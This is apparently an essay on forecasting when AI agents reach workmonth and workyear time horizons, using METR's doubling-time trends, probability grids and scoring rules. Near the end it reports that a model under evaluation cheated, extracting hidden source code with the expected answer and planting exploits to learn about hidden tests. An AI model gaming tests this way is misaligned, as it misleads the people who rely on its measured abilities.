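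A changing mix of tasks could also hide real improvement. Impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon without slowing its growth, as long as their share stays the same. If the share rises from 10 to 15 percent because people start giving agents more ambitious work, the 80% horizon falls by more than half, which cancels about four months of growth at METR's rate. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, so some effect of this kind is likely. But researchers also learn which jobs agents are good at, which would make agents seem to improve faster than they do.

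Earlier evidence is mixed. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", or features of real work such as unclear goals and limited feedback. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. In METR's merge study, the share of changes that maintainers would accept seemed to rise more slowly than the share that passed the tests, but METR considered that result only suggestive.

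Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent in November. On another benchmark, models and experts score the same conceptual arguments in philosophy and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continued, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd's explanation is that ease of checking is a matter of degree. The usual training methods still work when results are harder to check, but they take longer, and some of what models learn from mathematics and code carries over to these tasks.

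Todd estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on such tasks, not far from the 18 months implied by Naam's ratio of 33. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Most of the examples are still benchmarks, and none measures difficulty in human working time, so they show that agents are improving at less verifiable work but not that their horizons double every 3.6 months. The evidence for a lower starting point is therefore much stronger than the evidence for slower growth, at least at 50 percent success. At 80 percent, the success rate an Automated Coder would need, slower growth remains a serious possibility.

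### A much broader milestone

Forecasts of "human-level AI" can differ widely, partly because they refer to different achievements. Besides the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2026, they moved their median dates for it forward by about a year and a half, to earlier dates, much as they did for the Automated Coder.

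An Automated Coder only has to do one kind of work well enough for one employer. The broader milestone also requires success in fields such as law, teaching and management. If it allows no exceptions, it is reached only when AI succeeds in the last field. Suppose that by some year AI has a 99 percent chance of reaching the required level in each of 100 occupations. The chance that it has reached that level in all of them is only 37 percent if the occupations are independent, but close to 99 percent if success in every occupation depends on the same general ability.

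People who expect progress in one field to spread quickly to others will therefore put the two milestones close together. Todd, for example, thinks four more years of existing trends would probably produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-verify tasks. Someone who expects each profession to need its own data and years of practice could accept 2028 for the Automated Coder and still expect the broader milestone decades later. We can't tell from METR's trend which view is right, because nearly all its tasks come from software.

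## How would one make such a forecast today, and how wide should it be?

To forecast when agents will reach a given time horizon, one needs the target, the present horizon and a doubling time. If the doubling time stays constant, then

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon).

The logarithm counts the doublings between the present and the target.

### Dates for a workmonth and a workyear

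A forecast can start from the latest measurements, which Kinniment and colleagues published at METR in November 2026. Faisal gives GPT-6 Astra's horizon as about a workweek, or 40 hours, and adds that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates. The forecast runs from 3 September 2026, when the model was released, because METR's trend plots horizons against release dates. Counting from 20 November, when METR published the measurements, would make every forecast two and a half months too late.

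A workmonth of 167 hours is log₂(167 ÷ 40) = 2.06 doublings away, and a workyear of 2,000 hours is log₂(2,000 ÷ 40) = 5.64 doublings away. Three of METR's doubling times give these dates:

| Doubling time | Basis | Workmonth | Workyear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 7 months (April 2027) | 20 months (May 2028) |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023, version 1.1 tasks | 9 months (May 2027) | 24 months (September 2028) |
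| 7 months | Models since 2019, original tasks | 14 months (November 2027) | 40 months (December 2029) |

In February 2025, the same formula would have given June 2029. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a horizon of about an hour, so a workmonth was 7.4 doublings away, and Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at seven months. With the same target and doubling time, today's starting point gives November 2027, which is 19 months earlier because horizons have since doubled faster than every seven months.

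The formula also treats every doubling alike. Nguyen and Fithian's fitted curve supports this for tasks longer than 30 minutes, but their longest tasks were shorter than a workweek.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Because the formula works in doublings, a forecaster can convert any error or change of definition into months:

| Change | Doublings | Months at 3.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
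| Present horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 1.2 either way | 4 earlier or later |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 2.3 more | 8 later |
| A month's work for someone who knows the project | 2.3 to 4.2 more | 8 to 15 later |
| Waiting for the next public record-setter | | 1 later |

The factor of 2.3 is ErnestScribbler's figure for a systematic error in the human times. An error that large could put the workmonth anywhere from this month to August 2027, but it matters only if the forecast is about true hours. If the forecast is that METR will report a horizon of 167 hours, and METR keeps misjudging its tasks by the same factor, the error affects the later model too and cancels out. An error in one model's score does not cancel out, and METR said in March that having so few tasks often makes its confidence intervals a factor of two wide in each direction, which moves the date by 3.6 months either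 way.

The eight-month delay for 80% success assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon and grows at the same rate. METR expects similar growth at higher reliability, but its method measures the 80% horizon poorly. METR explained in January that its curve has too few adjustable numbers to fit the top and bottom separately, so an agent that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves give recent 80% horizons up to twice as long, and a full doubling would cut the delay to about five months. But if "80%" means the chance of success on a task picked at random, the tenfold drop estimated in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* adds 12 months to the original eight.

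The third row is about who does the month of work. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project. Based on the gap between contractors and maintainers on METR's own software, a maintainer's month of work could count as 5 to 18 workmonths on METR's scale.

The trend line can cross 167 hours on a day when no new model comes out, so waiting for a public release adds, on average, half the gap between record-setting models. Other releases don't count because they don't raise the best score. At the recent pace of records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the average wait is about a month.

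It is less clear that a workyear is a meaningful target. Cotra points out that a team can split most month-long projects into parts, but not an hour of debugging. A year-long software project may be many tasks of a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so precisely might itself take two months. But an agent would then need only a two-month horizon to handle the six-month project. A two-month horizon is 1.6 doublings below a six-month one, so agents would reach it nearly six months sooner.

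### If the doubling time changes

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace is one reason to expect shorter doubling times, and limits on money and computing power are a reason to expect longer ones. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes either 10 percent less or 10 percent more time than the last:

| Trend | Workmonth | Workyear |
|---|---|---|
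| Steepens by 10% per doubling | 7.0 months | 16 months (January 2028) |
| Stays constant | 7.4 months | 20 months (May 2028) |
| Flattens by 10% per doubling | 7.8 months | 26 months (October 2028) |

Bending the trend hardly changes the forecast date for the workmonth, because that milestone is only two doublings away. For the workyear, the steepening and flattening trends give dates more than nine months apart. By then the doubling time would be about two months on the steepening trend and six months on the flattening one.

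A forecaster can't determine which percentage to use from the past data, because curves that fit the data about equally well give very different forecasts. Fitting a curve that levels off won't reliably identify the ceiling either. METR warns that while growth is still exponential, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Weighting several reference classes

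Each doubling time in the first table comes from a different reference class, and forecasters often choose a number in between. For example, the 170-day doubling time that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected after GPT-5 is close to the midpoint of his estimates for 2025 (135 days) and for the longer record (210 days). This kind of blend gives a single date but doesn't show how far apart the classes are.

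A better approach is to keep the classes separate and give each a probability. Past accuracy can guide the choice. Forecasts from METR's January 2026 doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days missed GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours by 0.3, 0.7 and 1.4 doublings. If a typical error is one doubling, a bell curve gives a miss of *d* doublings a relative likelihood of

*e*^(−*d*²/2),

or 0.96, 0.78 and 0.38. Someone who trusted the three rates equally in January should now give them 45, 37 and 18 percent. A single test doesn't justify dropping the slow class.

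Suppose the forecaster gives today's fast, middle and slow rates 45, 35 and 20 percent. To allow for measurement error, the forecaster also gives a 50 percent chance that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, and 25 percent each to 20 and 80. The workyear is then this many months from September 2026:

| Present horizon | 3.6 months per doubling (45%) | 4.3 months (35%) | 7 months (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
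| 80 hours (25%) | 17 | 20 | 33 |
| 40 hours (50%) | 20 | 24 | 40 |
| 20 hours (25%) | 24 | 29 | 47 |

The probability of each cell is its row's percentage times its column's, so the 20 months in the middle row gets 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5 percent. Sorting the cells from earliest to latest and adding up their probabilities gives a spread of dates:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
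|---|---|---|---|
| Workmonth | December 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| Workyear | January 2028 | September 2028 | December 2029 |

From a present horizon of 40 hours, the average wait for agents with a one-workyear horizon is 25 months. A company deciding when its security must withstand such agents needs the early end of the range, and one planning to rely on them needs the late end, so the average alone would be of little use to either.

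These ranges are probably too narrow. The grid gives no chance of a workyear horizon before 2028, because every cell assumes a constant doubling time. Adding a one-in-four chance of the steepening trend and a one-in-four chance of the flattening one raises that probability only to 3 percent and barely moves the rest of the range. Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, would presumably choose a much higher probability. The disagreement is about how strongly AI speeds up its own development, and the release record isn't enough to resolve it.

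Cotra's January forecast gives some idea of how wide a range should be. Its 20th and 80th percentiles were 1.4 doublings apart, or eight to nine months at the long-run rate. That range proved barely wide enough, even though the forecast looked less than a year ahead. For a workyear, an 80 percent range from late 2027 to late 2030 seems more reasonable than the grid's. The late end is roughly when the seven-month trend would reach a workyear if it also flattened by 10 percent per doubling.

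### Counting generations instead

A forecaster who had only OpenAI's version numbers could say that GPT-7 is likely to arrive between May 2027 and June 2029, but not what it will be able to do. A later GPT-6 model, or one from another company, might reach the workmonth milestone, and a count of OpenAI's generations would not show it.

Counting model generations doesn't give the agents' present level, the distance to the milestone or the size of each step, so a forecaster would have to take these from METR's horizons to forecast a workyear. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 5.9 doublings on the revised tasks, and the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 3.5. The remaining 5.6 doublings could therefore take one generation or two. If they take two, each as long as the longest gap on record, the date could be as late as April 2032. Once the forecaster has METR's horizons, counting generations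 only adds uncertainty.

### Recording the forecast

"Agents will do month-long tasks by mid-2027" is too vague to score. On METR's tasks it might come true on time, while on OpenAI's internal work, Naam's ratio of 33 would delay it by about a year and a half. A forecaster could write down the workmonth forecast like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | METR's central estimate of the time horizon, at least 167 hours |
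| Task set | TH2, as METR used it in November 2026 |
| Success rate | 50%, with cheating counted as failure |
| Model | Any model on general sale, not internal or restricted ones |
| Date that counts | The day the model went on general sale |
| Forecast made | 5 December 2026 |
| Probabilities | 20% by 31 March 2027, 65% by 31 July 2027, 90% by 31 December 2027 |

The probabilities come from the grid, with a month added for the delay before public release. The grid gives 95 percent for the last date, but the forecast uses a lower figure to allow for a pause or a break in the trend.

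How cheating is treated can decide the result. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its simple ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR said the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how these attempts were detected and treated.

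The forecaster should also decide in advance how to handle a change in METR's task set. When it introduced version 1.1, METR (2026) re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, so it may never test the model that would decide the forecast on the old set. The forecaster could accept results from the new set or void the forecast. A similar rule is needed for horizons that METR considers too long to measure reliably, which on version 1.1 meant anything above 16 hours. METR also skips some models, and in May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as unmeasured. Since results can appear months after a release, the forecaster should wait until about three months after each deadline to score the forecast.

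A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The 65 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12 if a model with a 167-hour horizon is on sale by 31 July 2027, and 0.65² = 0.42 if not.
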